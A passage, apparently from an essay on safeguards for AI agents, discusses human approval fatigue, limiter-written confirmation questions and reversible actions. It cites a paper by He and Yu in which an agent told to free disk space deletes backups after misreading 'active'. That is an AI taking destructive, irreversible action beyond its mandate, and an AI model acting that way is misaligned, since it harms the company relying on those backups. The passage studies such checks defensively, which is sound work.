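He and Yu's fixed format also limits what an agent can do, but the agent fills in the form. If the agent doesn't identify the restore points as important, it may not list their survival among the conditions that must hold. The panel then has to notice what is missing.

Another option is to ask the person, who alone knows what the request meant, but this takes up their attention. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to read, the person spends 50 minutes a day approving. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, they will see one about every five days. He and Yu expect reviewers in this position to approve carelessly. Asking only about large or unusual actions saves time, but the limiter then has to recognise which actions are unusual.

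If the model writes the confirmation question, such as "Pay the plumber $180?", the user may approve without seeing that the account number is wrong. The limiter should write the question instead, using the values in the tool call. It could also ask the user to type the last four digits of the account from an earlier bill. As with pressing the brake in Honda's system, a person making the mistake is unlikely to do this by accident. This check takes longer than clicking "yes", and it can't be used for a new plumber because there is no earlier bill.

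Designers can also make mistakes reversible. A bank can hold a payment for a day, and a robot can keep everything from the table in a tray until the evening. The tray protects any medicine on the table without a rule about medicine, if someone checks it in time. Holding payments also delays the correct ones, and some actions, such as sending a confidential email, cannot be undone.

Keeping an action reversible sometimes conflicts with the purpose of the task. The agent in He and Yu's paper could have moved the backups to a holding folder, and an engineer could have restored them the next day. But the agent's job was to free disk space, and files in a holding folder on the same disk still take up space. The company would have to either pay for spare storage or let the agent delete files permanently and rely on it to interpret "active" correctly.
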